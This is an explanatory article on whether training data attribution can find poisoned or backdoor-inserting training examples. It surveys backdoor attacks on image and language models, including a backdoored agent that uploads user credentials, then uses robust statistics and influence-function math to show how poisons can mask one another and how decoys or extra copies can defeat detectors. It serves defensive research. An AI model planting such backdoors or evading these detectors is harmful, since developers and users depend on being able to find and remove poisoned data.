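# Can training data attribution reliably find poisoned or backdoor-inserting examples?

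## What are poisoned training examples, and what would it mean to find them?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. An image classifier learns its behaviour from labelled pictures, and a language model learns from a very large body of text, much of which its developers copied from the public web. An attacker who can get material into the training data can change what the finished model does without editing its code or its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A *poisoned example* is a training example that an attacker added or altered for this purpose.

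*Training data attribution* scores training examples by how much each contributed to a particular behaviour of a model. If poisoned examples cause a model to misbehave, they should score high for that misbehaviour, and the developer can remove them and retrain the model. Finding them is difficult because there may be only a few hundred among many millions of documents, and whoever inserted them had good reason to hide them.

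### Backdoors, triggers and clean labels

Much of the research concerns *backdoors*, which are behaviours that a model learns from poisoned examples and shows only when a chosen *trigger* is in the input. The trigger can be a visual pattern, a phrase or a condition such as the date. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so it passes ordinary tests.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a hypothetical attacker who wants a face recognition system that controls a door to mistake anyone for one particular employee. The trigger is an ordinary pair of reading glasses, and the poisoned examples are pictures that contain the glasses and are labeled with the employee's name. After training, the system identifies different people wearing those glasses as the employee, while a different pair has no effect. With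 triggers of this general kind, where a pattern is added to the picture, about 50 poisoned examples in a training set of about 600,000 gave the attacker a success rate above 90%.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes a cruder backdoor for language models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A model trained on enough of these documents wrote gibberish after the trigger appeared in a prompt, but otherwise wrote fluent prose.

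A careful human reader could spot either kind of poison, because the gibberish is obvious and the face has the wrong name on it. The same is true of BadNets, the simplest image recipe, which *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning (2026)* followed. The attacker stamps a small white square into the corner of a picture and changes its label to the target class. In *clean-label poison*, the attacker alters only pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct to a human reader, but the model still learns to associate the added pattern with the class. These attacks can need many more poisoned examples. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling (2026)* had to poison half of the target class because two clean-label attacks succeeded only 48% and 2% of the time with a tenth of it poisoned.

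A similar trick can work on language models. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) added a trigger word to harmful questions and paired them with the one-word answer "Sure". The training data contained no harmful answers, yet some of the resulting models gave harmful answers to new questions that included the trigger.

Poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a planted word, such as a country's name, when given a particular kind of task, such as writing a poem from a title. With ten poisoned examples among 1,000, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of 12 models in their most vulnerable configuration, although the average over all configurations was about 39%. A search for strange strings would have found little in these examples.

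### Tracing, screening and input detection

Most data checks look for examples that are odd in themselves, and most model tests show that a model misbehaves but not why. Attribution is meant to trace a bad output back to its causes in the training data. It starts from a *query*, the input and output the investigator wants to explain, and ranks training examples by how much they contributed to that output. In principle, it could identify a poisoned example that looks innocent, because the ranking depends on each example's effect on the model.

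That is *tracing*, and it requires somebody to have already caught the model misbehaving. Gibberish in a user's log, for example, gives a developer a query. A developer who has just bought a dataset has no query yet, and with a backdoor may never get one, because only the attacker knows the trigger. Looking for poison without a query is *screening*. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy (2026)* describes a family of screening defences called "dataset splitting", which divide a suspect dataset into a poisoned part and a benign part and train only on the benign part.

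*Input detection* happens later, and checks the inputs a model receives while it is in use. Souly and colleagues list one approach, which is to look for anomalies in a prompt, such as very improbable tokens. This causes false alarms, because real text is full of anomalies. Input detection can protect users, but it leaves every poisoned example in the training data. The same is true of monitors that watch what a model does. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that uploads its user's credentials once the system date reaches 2026, and a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. The monitor caught every instance of the one malicious command they tried, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. It needs no access to the training data, but it doesn't help find the conversations that taught the agent to steal credentials.

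Success at one of these tasks is therefore poor evidence of success at the others. A method that can trace a model's gibberish output to the training examples that caused it may be useless for screening, because screening starts without a bad output to trace.

### Measuring a find, and why rarity matters

*Recall* is the share of poisoned examples that a method flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that are in fact poisoned. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean examples that the method flags by mistake. When poison is rare, a low false-alarm rate does not bring high precision with it. Take 250 poisoned documents in a collection of 1,000,000, and a detector that catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags only 1% of clean documents. It flags about 247.5 poisoned documents on average and about 9,997.5 clean ones:

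precision = 247.5 / (247.5 + 9,997.5) ≈ 2.4%

About 41 of every 42 flagged documents are clean. To raise precision to one half at the same recall, the detector would have to flag only about one in every 4,000 clean documents.

Attribution methods usually produce a ranking, which researchers often summarize in one number. *AUROC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cut-off moves. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned example outranks a randomly chosen clean one, so a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. *AUPRC* is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. A random ranking's AUPRC is about the share of poison in the data, which is 0.00025 in the example. The detector above has an AUROC of 0.99 and an AUPRC of about 0.024. Both figures are correct, but only the AUPRC reflects the ten thousand documents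 an investigator would have to read.

Two further measures concern the attack itself. *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. The *removal test* consists of deleting the flagged examples, retraining the model, and measuring the attack success rate again. Retraining takes a lot of compute, but it shows whether removing those examples stops the attack, which is what a developer most wants to know.

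### How few poisons an attack needs

Researchers long described poisoning attacks by the share of training data the attacker controls, for example 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so if an attack needs a fixed share, the attacker would have to insert more poisoned examples, and attacks would get harder as models grow. In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies AI risks) and the Alan Turing Institute, with academic colleagues, tested this using the gibberish backdoor.

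Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size got about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in each dataset, and for the two smaller sizes they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models. To measure the attack, they had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, a measure of how improbable text is. An increase of 50 already means the text is visibly degraded.

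The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250, when perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

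The pattern held in fine-tuning, the shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. The team needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to teach OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to switch into German at a trigger with a success rate above 80%, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The number does depend on how the model is trained. In the 1,000-example setting, it rose from 20 to 90 as the team lowered the learning rate, the size of each training step, by a factor of sixteen. Further training on clean data also weakened the backdoors, and in some fine-tuning runs almost removed them. In its own summary, Anthropic left open whether the result extends to larger models or more harmful behaviour.

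Later experiments support the emphasis on counts, but the count needed was not always 250. Tan and colleagues found a threshold near 50 examples for their "Sure" backdoor, largely independent of dataset size and of model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors (2026)*, which studies small add-on sets of weights that users share and download, reports success above 90% from 23 examples. The credential-stealing agent needed far more. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the poisoned and clean data separately across 161 fine-tuning runs, and no backdoor took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data.

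Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the hardest test so far in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the initial web text, then used several stages of clean training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. With 250 poisoned documents, it never fired in five runs. With 2,500, a 4-billion-parameter agent ran the script at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, roughly 500,000 documents, success by the same measure averaged 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5% when it was a rare string. These runs do not settle whether this kind of attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training text. For the rare string, 50,000 documents gave success rates of 0.6%, 20.8%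 and 0.8% at three model sizes, but each size had only one run, and the variation looks more like noise than a consistent pattern.

The attacker must also get the documents into the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the odds for comments posted on public web pages. About 3.4% of pages had comments, text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. At those rates, about 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try some 190,000 pages to land 250 documents, which is manageable with a script.

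The number of poisoned examples can also be misleading by itself. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to speak German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. But a copy fine-tuned on the same lists mixed with 100,000 clean lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael. Their explanation is that without the clean lists for contrast, the model can't tell whether the German goes with the name or with the task.

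All this complicates the removal test. Suppose an attacker plants 500 of the gibberish documents. A method that finds 200 of them with no false alarms leaves 300 behind, and the attack probably survives. A method that finds 400 leaves 100, and the attack probably fails even though a fifth of the poison is still there. Near the threshold, the result depends heavily on chance. In one setting, Pallakonda and colleagues repeated the same training with four random seeds and got attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, so a single retraining proves little. And in the German experiment, deleting the 100,000 clean lists would remove the backdoor as surely as deleting the 5,000 poisoned ones, so the test can show that a set of examples mattered to the attack but not whether an attacker planted them.

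### What "reliable" has to mean

If a few hundred documents are enough to poison a model, a filter needs near-perfect recall, as Hu and colleagues conclude. Even 99% recall may not be enough, because an attacker who expects such a filter can plant 25,000 documents so that 250 get through. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what the developer does with flagged documents. A developer can delete ten thousand innocent web pages from a million with little loss, but far fewer false alarms are tolerable if someone has to read every flagged page or if its writer will be accused.

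Good results on one attack don't show that a detector will work on others. In *RPP (2026)*, activation clustering, which groups training examples by the model's internal response to them, caught 97.8% of BadNets poison and wrongly flagged 2.8% of clean examples. Against Narcissus, a clean-label attack, it caught 9.3% of the poison and wrongly flagged 26.7% of clean examples, which is worse than picking at random. Poisoned examples can also make one another harder to detect, an effect that statisticians call masking.

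A method for finding poison is reliable if it combines high recall with a false-alarm rate its user can tolerate, across many kinds of attack and even against an adaptive attacker, who knows the method and designs the poison to evade it.

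## What do influence and breakdown mean in robust statistics?

Statisticians scored data points by their effect on a result long before language models existed. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of how estimates behave when some of the data are wrong. Its two main measures are the *influence function*, which describes how fast an estimate changes when the data include slightly more of one value, and the *breakdown point*, which describes how much of the data must be bad before the estimate becomes worthless. Many attribution methods derive from the influence function, but an attacker who plants 250 documents that all push in the same direction poses a problem closer to the one the breakdown point measures.

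### The influence of one point

Take the list 2, 3, 5, 6, 9. Its mean and its median are both 5. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated an estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied its first derivative. Call the distribution F and the estimate T(F). Mix in a small fraction ε of new data, all at a single value x, and see how fast the estimate moves:

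IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + εδₓ) − T(F)] / ε

Here δₓ is a distribution with all of its weight at x.

The mean of the mixture is (1 − ε)·5 + εx, so the influence of x on the mean is x − 5. A new value of 9 has influence 4, and a new value of 905 has influence 900. A single extreme value can therefore have arbitrarily large influence.

Influence on the median, by contrast, doesn't grow as x moves further away. Suppose the data follow a smooth distribution with median m and density f(m) there, and the new data lie above m. The new median m′ must have half of all the data below it, so (1 − ε)F(m′) = 1/2, which makes F(m′) about 1/2 + ε/2. Since F rises at the rate f(m) near m, the median moves up by about ε / (2f(m)). The influence is therefore 1 / (2f(m)) for any x above the median and −1 / (2f(m)) for any x below it. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, it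 is about 1.25 whether x is 3 or 3 million. In the short list, which has gaps between its values, a very small extra weight doesn't move the median. Adding a whole sixth value above 6 moves it from 5 to 5.5, however large that value is.

For a fitted model, analysts compute the same derivative by giving one data point slightly more weight, and influence functions for neural networks start from this calculation.

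### How many bad points it takes

According to Davies and Gather in *The Breakdown Point*, Hampel also introduced the breakdown point in 1968. Donoho and Huber developed the commonly used finite-sample version in the early 1980s. It is the smallest fraction of a sample that someone would have to replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

Replacing a single value can move the mean arbitrarily far. Replacing the 9 in the list with 900 raises the mean from 5 to 183.2, and a larger replacement would raise it further. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/5 here and 1/n for a sample of n values, which is close to zero when n is large. Replacing the 6 and the 9 with enormous numbers does not change the median, and whichever two values an attacker replaces, the median stays between 2 and 9. An attacker who replaces three values can make the median any number, so its breakdown point is 3/5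 here. It approaches one half as the sample grows.

Influence is a local measure that concerns one point while the rest of the data stay fixed, whereas breakdown is global and concerns a set of points that somebody may have chosen together. No single replacement can move the median of the list outside the range from 3 to 6, but three replacements can move it to a million, and we could not infer this from the limit on single replacements.

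A poisoning attacker usually aims for less than breakdown. The gibberish backdoor, for example, changed only what a model wrote after the trigger. An attack can therefore succeed completely while the estimator is still far from its breakdown point.

### Masking and swamping

Detecting bad points raises a further problem, because a detector has to estimate what good data look like from a sample that includes the bad points. A simple rule is to flag every value more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Robust estimators*, a section of an online statistics textbook, reports that this rule flags about one value in 371 when the data are normally distributed. It also warns that outliers distort the sample mean and variance and may go undetected as a result. In the list containing 900, for example, the mean is 183.2 and the standard deviation is about 358.4, so 900 lies just under two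 standard deviations from the mean and the rule does not flag it.

A simple case allows an exact calculation. Suppose a fraction p of the points sit at one extreme value L and the rest sit at zero. The mean is pL and the standard deviation is L√(p(1 − p)). The *z-score* of each outlier, its distance from the mean in standard deviations, is

z = (L − pL) / (L√(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p)/p)

The distance L cancels, so moving the outliers further away doesn't make them easier to detect. Their z-score is about 9.9 when they make up p = 1% of the data, about 4.4 at 5%, and exactly 3 at 10%. No outlier in this arrangement can therefore exceed three standard deviations once the outliers make up a tenth of the data.

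A single outlier can have a very high z-score, but a large group of points cannot have a very high average z-score. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, prove that the average z-score of a fraction p of the data cannot exceed √((1 − p)/p). A group reaches this limit when its members all share one value and the remaining points all share a lower one. A tenth of a dataset might include one value with a z-score of 8, but the average z-score of that tenth cannot exceed 3.

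This is masking, in which bad points hide one another. The opposite error is *swamping*, in which bad points make good points look bad. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, give an example with a single outlier. They drew 1,000 points around the line y = −x, with random noise of standard deviation 1, and added one point at x = y = 1,000,000. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, then gives a slope of nearly +1. The distant point pulls the line almost through itself, so it has almost no residual (the gap between a point and the fitted line). A clean point at x = 2, however, should have y near −2 and now lies about four units below the line. Anyone who ranks the points by residual would suspect the clean data instead of the outlier.

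The usual remedy is to measure distance with estimates that a minority of outliers cannot move far. The median replaces the mean, and the *median absolute deviation*, which is the median distance from the median, replaces the standard deviation. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives a robust standard deviation, on the same scale as the ordinary one for normal data. In the list with 900, the median is 5 and the distances from it are 3, 2, 0, 1 and 895, so the median absolute deviation is 2. The value 900 is about 302 robust standard deviations from the median, and every other value is within about one.

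The remedy also works on the 10% case. If 90% of the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10% are at 100, each outlier has an ordinary z-score of just under 3. Its robust score is about 87 and rises as the outliers move further out. This protection fails once outliers make up more than half of the data, because the median moves to them and the clean values then look like outliers.

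Regression has similar remedies. Huang and colleagues describe one that Atkinson proposed in 1986, which fits subsamples of the data by a method that resists outliers, uses those fits to identify suspect points, and only then applies influence measures to individual points.

### Fifty identical poisons

A backdoor gets around the requirement for a clean majority, because clean examples seldom contain the trigger. *Ridge regression*, which chooses a model's weights to minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on the squared weights, is simple enough to show the consequences exactly. Suppose a training set has 50 identical poisoned examples with the label 1. They are the only examples that use a trigger feature, and they use no other feature. With a penalty of 1, the trigger's weight w minimises

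50(1 − w)² + w²

and the solution is w = 50/51, or about 0.98. An input with the trigger gets almost the whole of the attacker's label.

If one poison counts 1 + ε times instead of once, the trigger's weight becomes (50 + ε)/(51 + ε). The poison's influence is the derivative of this weight at ε = 0, which is 1/51², or about 0.00038. Adding up the influences of all 50 poisons gives a predicted drop of 50/51², about 0.019, if they are all removed. Removing them actually lowers the weight to zero, a drop of about 0.98, which is 51 times the prediction.

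| Poisons removed | Trigger weight afterwards | True drop | Drop predicted from summed influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 25 | 0.962 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| 40 | 0.909 | 0.071 | 0.015 |
| 49 | 0.500 | 0.480 | 0.019 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.980 | 0.019 |

Each score accurately predicts the effect of removing a single poison. Summing the scores to predict the effect of removing all 50 fails, because each score measures the effect of removing one copy while the other 49 stay in the data, where they make the 50th nearly redundant. Refitting the model exactly without one poison doesn't help, since the drop is 1/2,550 and fifty such drops add up to only 0.02. The error grows with the amount of poison, and with n identical poisons, the true drop from removing them all is n + 1 times the predicted one.

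Influence can also fail to rank the poisons first, which matters even to a developer who only wants a ranking and may not care about the size of the error. If the query concerns only the trigger's weight, every clean example has zero influence and the 50 poisons fill the top 50 places. But real queries seldom isolate the trigger. Suppose the suspicious input contains the trigger and one ordinary feature, which appears in just five clean examples, again with the label 1 and no other features. The ordinary feature's weight is 5/6, and each of the five clean examples has an influence of 1/36 on the output, about 72 times that of a poison. All five therefore rank above all 50 poisons, even though the trigger contributes more to the output (0.98 against 0.83).

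Robust averaging does not help here. The 50 poisoned examples might be only 0.005% of a million examples, but they are the only evidence about the trigger's weight, so a median over the examples that bear on the trigger would include only poisoned ones.

### Which few points would overturn a result?

The developer needs to know which few examples, if dropped together, would change the model's behaviour. Broderick and colleagues ask a similar question about published economics studies, where the conclusion might depend on a handful of households. They fix a small fraction of the data, such as 0.1%, and look for the set of at most that size whose removal changes the result most. Trying every set is impractical. There are about a billion ways to choose 4 points from 400, so rerunning a one-second analysis for each would take more than 33 years.

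Broderick and colleagues use influence to approximate the effect of removing data points. They give every point a weight, compute the derivative of the result with respect to each weight, and select the points whose removal should move the result furthest in the chosen direction. The predicted change is the sum of those points' estimated effects. The analyst can then delete the selected points and rerun the analysis once. If the conclusion changes, the rerun shows that removing a small set is enough to change it, however crude the approximation was. If it does not, some other small set might still change it.

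A striking example is a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. The original analysis estimated that access to loans changed a household's business profit by −4.55 dollars every two weeks, with a standard error of 5.88, so the effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero. One household had an influence score of 4.95, meaning that the estimate was predicted to rise to 0.40 without it. Refitting the model without that household gave 0.4. Removing 15 households produced an estimate of 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a statistically significant benefit.

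The analysis does not show that anything was wrong with those households. Broderick and colleagues show that a small set of data points can decide a conclusion even when the model is exactly right and the data contain no gross outliers. Whether such a set exists depends mostly on how large a change would reverse the conclusion, relative to the noise in the estimate. Collecting more data may not help, because standard errors shrink towards zero as a sample grows, but the change an analyst can produce by dropping the most influential 1% of it does not. For poison detection, a small set with a large effect is therefore a reason to look more closely but not proof of an attack, since honest data can contain such sets too.

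The approximation has theoretical guarantees for removing small fractions of the data, provided the fit responds smoothly enough. In one simulation with 5,000 points, it was very accurate for removals of up to about 2.5%. The ridge example shows that a small fraction is not sufficient by itself, because fifty examples can be a tiny share of a dataset and still contain all of its information about one feature.

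### Why the search is hard

Huang and colleagues tested this shortcut and several rivals on regressions in which dropping less than about 1% of the data reverses the sign of a slope. The influence-based method selected a clean point in the example with one point at a million. In linear regression, a point's influence score is its residual times a term that depends on its position relative to the other inputs. They prove that this score goes to zero for a sufficiently extreme outlier. Deleting each point in turn and refitting the regression exactly solves the case of one outlier.

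Measuring the exact effect of deleting each point separately fails once there are two outliers. Huang and colleagues also prove that when two neighbouring points move off to infinity together, the sum of their separate deletion effects goes to zero, while the effect of deleting both can remain large. This is like the ridge result, but without the penalty and with points that are not quite identical. In a simulation, ten distant points changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Both additive methods, which rank points by their single effects and add them up, selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and deleting the selected points did not make the slope negative again.

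The same failure occurred in real measurements. In a dataset of 65,539 points on gene activity in the mouse brain, removing 172 points changed the slope between two genes from 0.536 to −0.003. The additive methods could not reverse the sign even when allowed to remove 656 points.

A *greedy* search found the 172. It deletes the most influential point, refits the model, recomputes every score and repeats, so deleting one point can expose others that it had masked. The version with exact deletions was the only method that passed all of Huang and colleagues' tests. On simulated data with 75,000 points and 50 variables, it took about 75 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for its additive counterpart. That is reasonable for a regression, but for a language model each refit could be another training run.

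Those tests also had no adversary, and greedy search fails on some artificial datasets, including the ridge example with the ordinary feature. With a budget of 50 deletions, an exact greedy search removes the five clean examples first, because deleting each one lowers the output more than deleting a poison would. It then removes 45 poisons, leaving five, and the trigger keeps a weight of 5/6. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) also examines how influence-based greedy methods fail in linear regression. According to Huang and colleagues, it separates two effects: amplification, where points have more effect together than their individual effects suggest, and cancellation, where they work against each other.

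Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem, whatever method is used. Moitra and Rohatgi, in *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions* (2022), study the smallest number of data points that an analyst must remove to bring one regression coefficient to zero, allowing points to be partly removed. They prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that an exact algorithm's running time grows as the number of data points raised to a power proportional to the number of variables, so an exact calculation may be manageable with two variables but is infeasible with thousands.

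Finding a decisive set is also easier than ruling one out, since a single refit can confirm a candidate set. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, improved on earlier search methods but still ran into serious computational bottlenecks when they tried to prove that no small decisive set exists, even in regressions with three variables. A developer who wants assurance that a dataset is free of poison needs that kind of proof. Certified training instead builds models whose outputs provably cannot change much when a few training examples change.

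*Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) describes a version of the problem that comes closest to tracing a backdoor. The task is to find the smallest set of training points whose removal would push the model's prediction for one new input across a decision boundary. For a poisoned classifier, the new input would be a picture with the trigger, and the set would ideally consist of the poisoned examples.

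### The breakdown point of a detector

If poisoned data can distort an estimate, they can also distort the scores that are supposed to expose them. This suggests measuring the detector's own breakdown point, meaning how much of the data an attacker must control before the ranking becomes arbitrary. Davies and Gather did something similar for simple data in *The identification of multiple outliers*. They applied breakdown points to rules that identify outliers and found that rules based on robust statistics reach the highest possible values. Extending this to attribution rankings is an application of the idea, not a standard theorem. Even for ordinary estimates, Davies and Gather write in *The Breakdown Point* that generalisations beyond location, scale and regression have come "with more or less success".

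A ranking can fail a developer before it becomes completely arbitrary, because it only has to place most of the poison below the point where the developer stops reading. By that standard, the rule of flagging values more than three standard deviations from the mean is very fragile. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 clean values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plus ten poisoned values at 20. Each poisoned value has a z-score of about 8.9, so the rule catches all ten. If the attacker adds a single decoy at 10,000, the standard deviation rises to about 314, the z-score of each poisoned value falls to 0.03, and the rule flags only the decoy. A developer who deletes the decoy and runs the rule again will find the other ten, and a detector that uses the median and the median absolute deviation would have caught them the first time.

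The ridge ranking is fragile for a different reason. With n identical poisons, each scores 1/(n + 1)², so the attacker can lower every poison's score by adding copies, which also strengthens the backdoor. For the input that also contains the ordinary feature, that feature's five clean examples score 1/36 each, so six poisons, at 1/49 each, rank below all five. The trigger's weight is then 0.86. Six poisons are enough to do this whatever the size of the dataset, so the ranking's breakdown point, as a share of the data, goes to zero as the dataset grows, just as the mean's does.

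That result depends on the query, because the same six poisons would rank highest if the query were the trigger feature alone. A detector's breakdown point is therefore meaningful only if we specify the kind of query and the number of examples someone will inspect. The breakdown point also depends on what the attacker can add. Identical copies are easy to find by searching for duplicates, so a careful attacker would vary them, and the exact factor of n + 1 would no longer hold. Huang and colleagues' result on pairs of points suggests that near-copies can still mask each other.

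## How do the standard attribution methods score a training example?

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to delete it and retrain, but doing this for each of a million documents would mean training a million more models. The standard attribution methods instead estimate the effect from one or a few trained models. Most of them compare two *gradients*. The query's gradient shows how fast the suspicious output changes as each weight changes. The training example's gradient shows which way training on it pushes the weights. An example scores high if it pushes the weights in a direction that makes the suspicious output more likely.

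### Koh and Liang's influence function

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied Hampel's derivative to modern machine learning. In what follows, θ is the model's weights, L(z, θ) is the loss on an example z (the error that training reduces), and R(θ) is the average loss over all n training examples. The derivation assumes that training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise R. Giving z a little extra weight ε changes the best weights to θ̂(ε), which minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ).

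The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every small ε

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiate this with respect to ε and set ε to zero. The result is

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Here H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Let f(θ) be the behaviour under investigation, such as the log-probability of a piece of gibberish. By the chain rule,

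df/dε = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

This is the influence of z on the query. Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted drop in f without z is the influence divided by n.

Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the resistance of the other training examples. It reduces an example's influence in directions where moving the weights would raise the loss on many of them. In the ridge example with 50 identical poisons, this makes the poisons harder to detect. With half the squared error as the loss, and sums instead of averages, the model's error on each poison is 1/51, so each poison's gradient also has size 1/51. The curvature along the trigger's weight is 51, of which 50 comes from the poisons themselves, so the inverse Hessian divides the gradient by 51. This gives the influence of 1/51² calculated earlier. Adding copies therefore lowers each poison's score both by shrinking the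 model's error on it and by increasing the curvature.

The derivation needs four assumptions. Training must have reached a minimum, or the first equation does not hold. The Hessian must be invertible, so the loss cannot be flat in any direction. The change must be small, which is reasonable for one example in a million but not for 50 poisons that contain all the evidence about a trigger. The loss must also be smooth. When Koh and Liang tried a classifier whose loss has a kink, the scores greatly overestimated the effect of deleting an example until the loss was replaced with a smooth approximation.

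### Damping and EK-FAC

Neural networks usually break the first two assumptions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights fit the data equally well, so the Hessian has flat directions and sometimes negative curvature. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small number λ to the curvature in every direction by replacing H with H + λI. With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and Liang used for a small unconverged network, a curvature of −0.002 becomes 0.008. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that damping is equivalent to penalising any movement away from the trained weights. Their paper, *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replaces the inverse Hessian with a covariance over nearby weights.

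Damping also makes the score an estimate of how the model would change if it trained slightly more on z while staying close to its present weights and outputs. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which computed such scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters, cautions that this local measure probably misses larger reorganisations during training.

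The size of the Hessian is a separate problem, because a model with a billion weights has one with 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building the full matrix. For each query, they compute H⁻¹∇f once through repeated multiplication, then take its dot product with every training gradient. For a large network, the multiplication can take thousands of rounds per query.

*EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) instead builds a compressed version of the curvature that is easy to invert. It starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that never has negative curvature, and ignores interactions between layers. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block of the matrix has 10¹² entries. Each weight's gradient is the product of an input to the layer and an error signal coming back from its output. If the inputs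 and error signals are independent, two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, one for each, are enough to describe the block, and they can be inverted separately.

A layer's inputs and output gradients are not really independent, so EK-FAC makes a correction. It finds the principal directions of the two small matrices built from them, then measures the average squared gradient along each of the million combined directions. Damping adds λ to each measurement. The layer now needs about three million stored numbers instead of a trillion.

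Fitting EK-FAC takes a lot of compute but happens only once per model. After that, most of the compute goes to the training gradients. Computing them for an entire pretraining corpus costs as much as pretraining the model, which is millions of dollars. The 2023 language-model study tried two ways to reduce this cost. The first considers only the 10,000 sequences that share the most distinctive words with the query. This could find poison that contains an unusual trigger word, but it would discard poison related to the query only in meaning. The second compresses hundreds of query gradients so that they fit in memory together, then compares each training gradient with all of them at once.

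The study also scored only the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's weights, so the scores leave out any influence that passes through changes to the attention weights.

### Gradient dot products and TracIn

With very heavy damping, the inverse of H + λI is nearly the same in every direction, and the influence function becomes a plain dot product of the two gradients, multiplied by a constant. The same dot product also follows from a single step of training. In the basic form of gradient descent, a step of size η on example z changes the weights from θ to θ′ = θ − η∇L(z, θ). The loss on the query q then falls by approximately

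L(q, θ) − L(q, θ′) ≈ η ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), adds up these reductions over every step that used z. If each training step used one example and the reductions were measured exactly, the scores of all training examples would add up to the total reduction in the query's loss. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contain copies of an example. Deleting one copy may change nothing even though the copies together had a large effect, but TracIn gives each copy credit for the steps that used it.

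Following every step would mean replaying the whole training run, so the practical version uses *checkpoints*, the copies of the weights that developers save at intervals:

TracIn(z, q) ≈ Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(q, θᵢ)

TracIn's sum runs over checkpoints and assumes that the model saw each example once between consecutive checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that using only selected checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate. The choice of checkpoint also matters because gradients shrink late in training as the loss flattens. On handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step calculation than the last one did. Yet according to *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024), people often use only the last checkpoint to save computation, which reduces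 TracIn to one gradient dot product.

### A clean example that outranks fifty poisons

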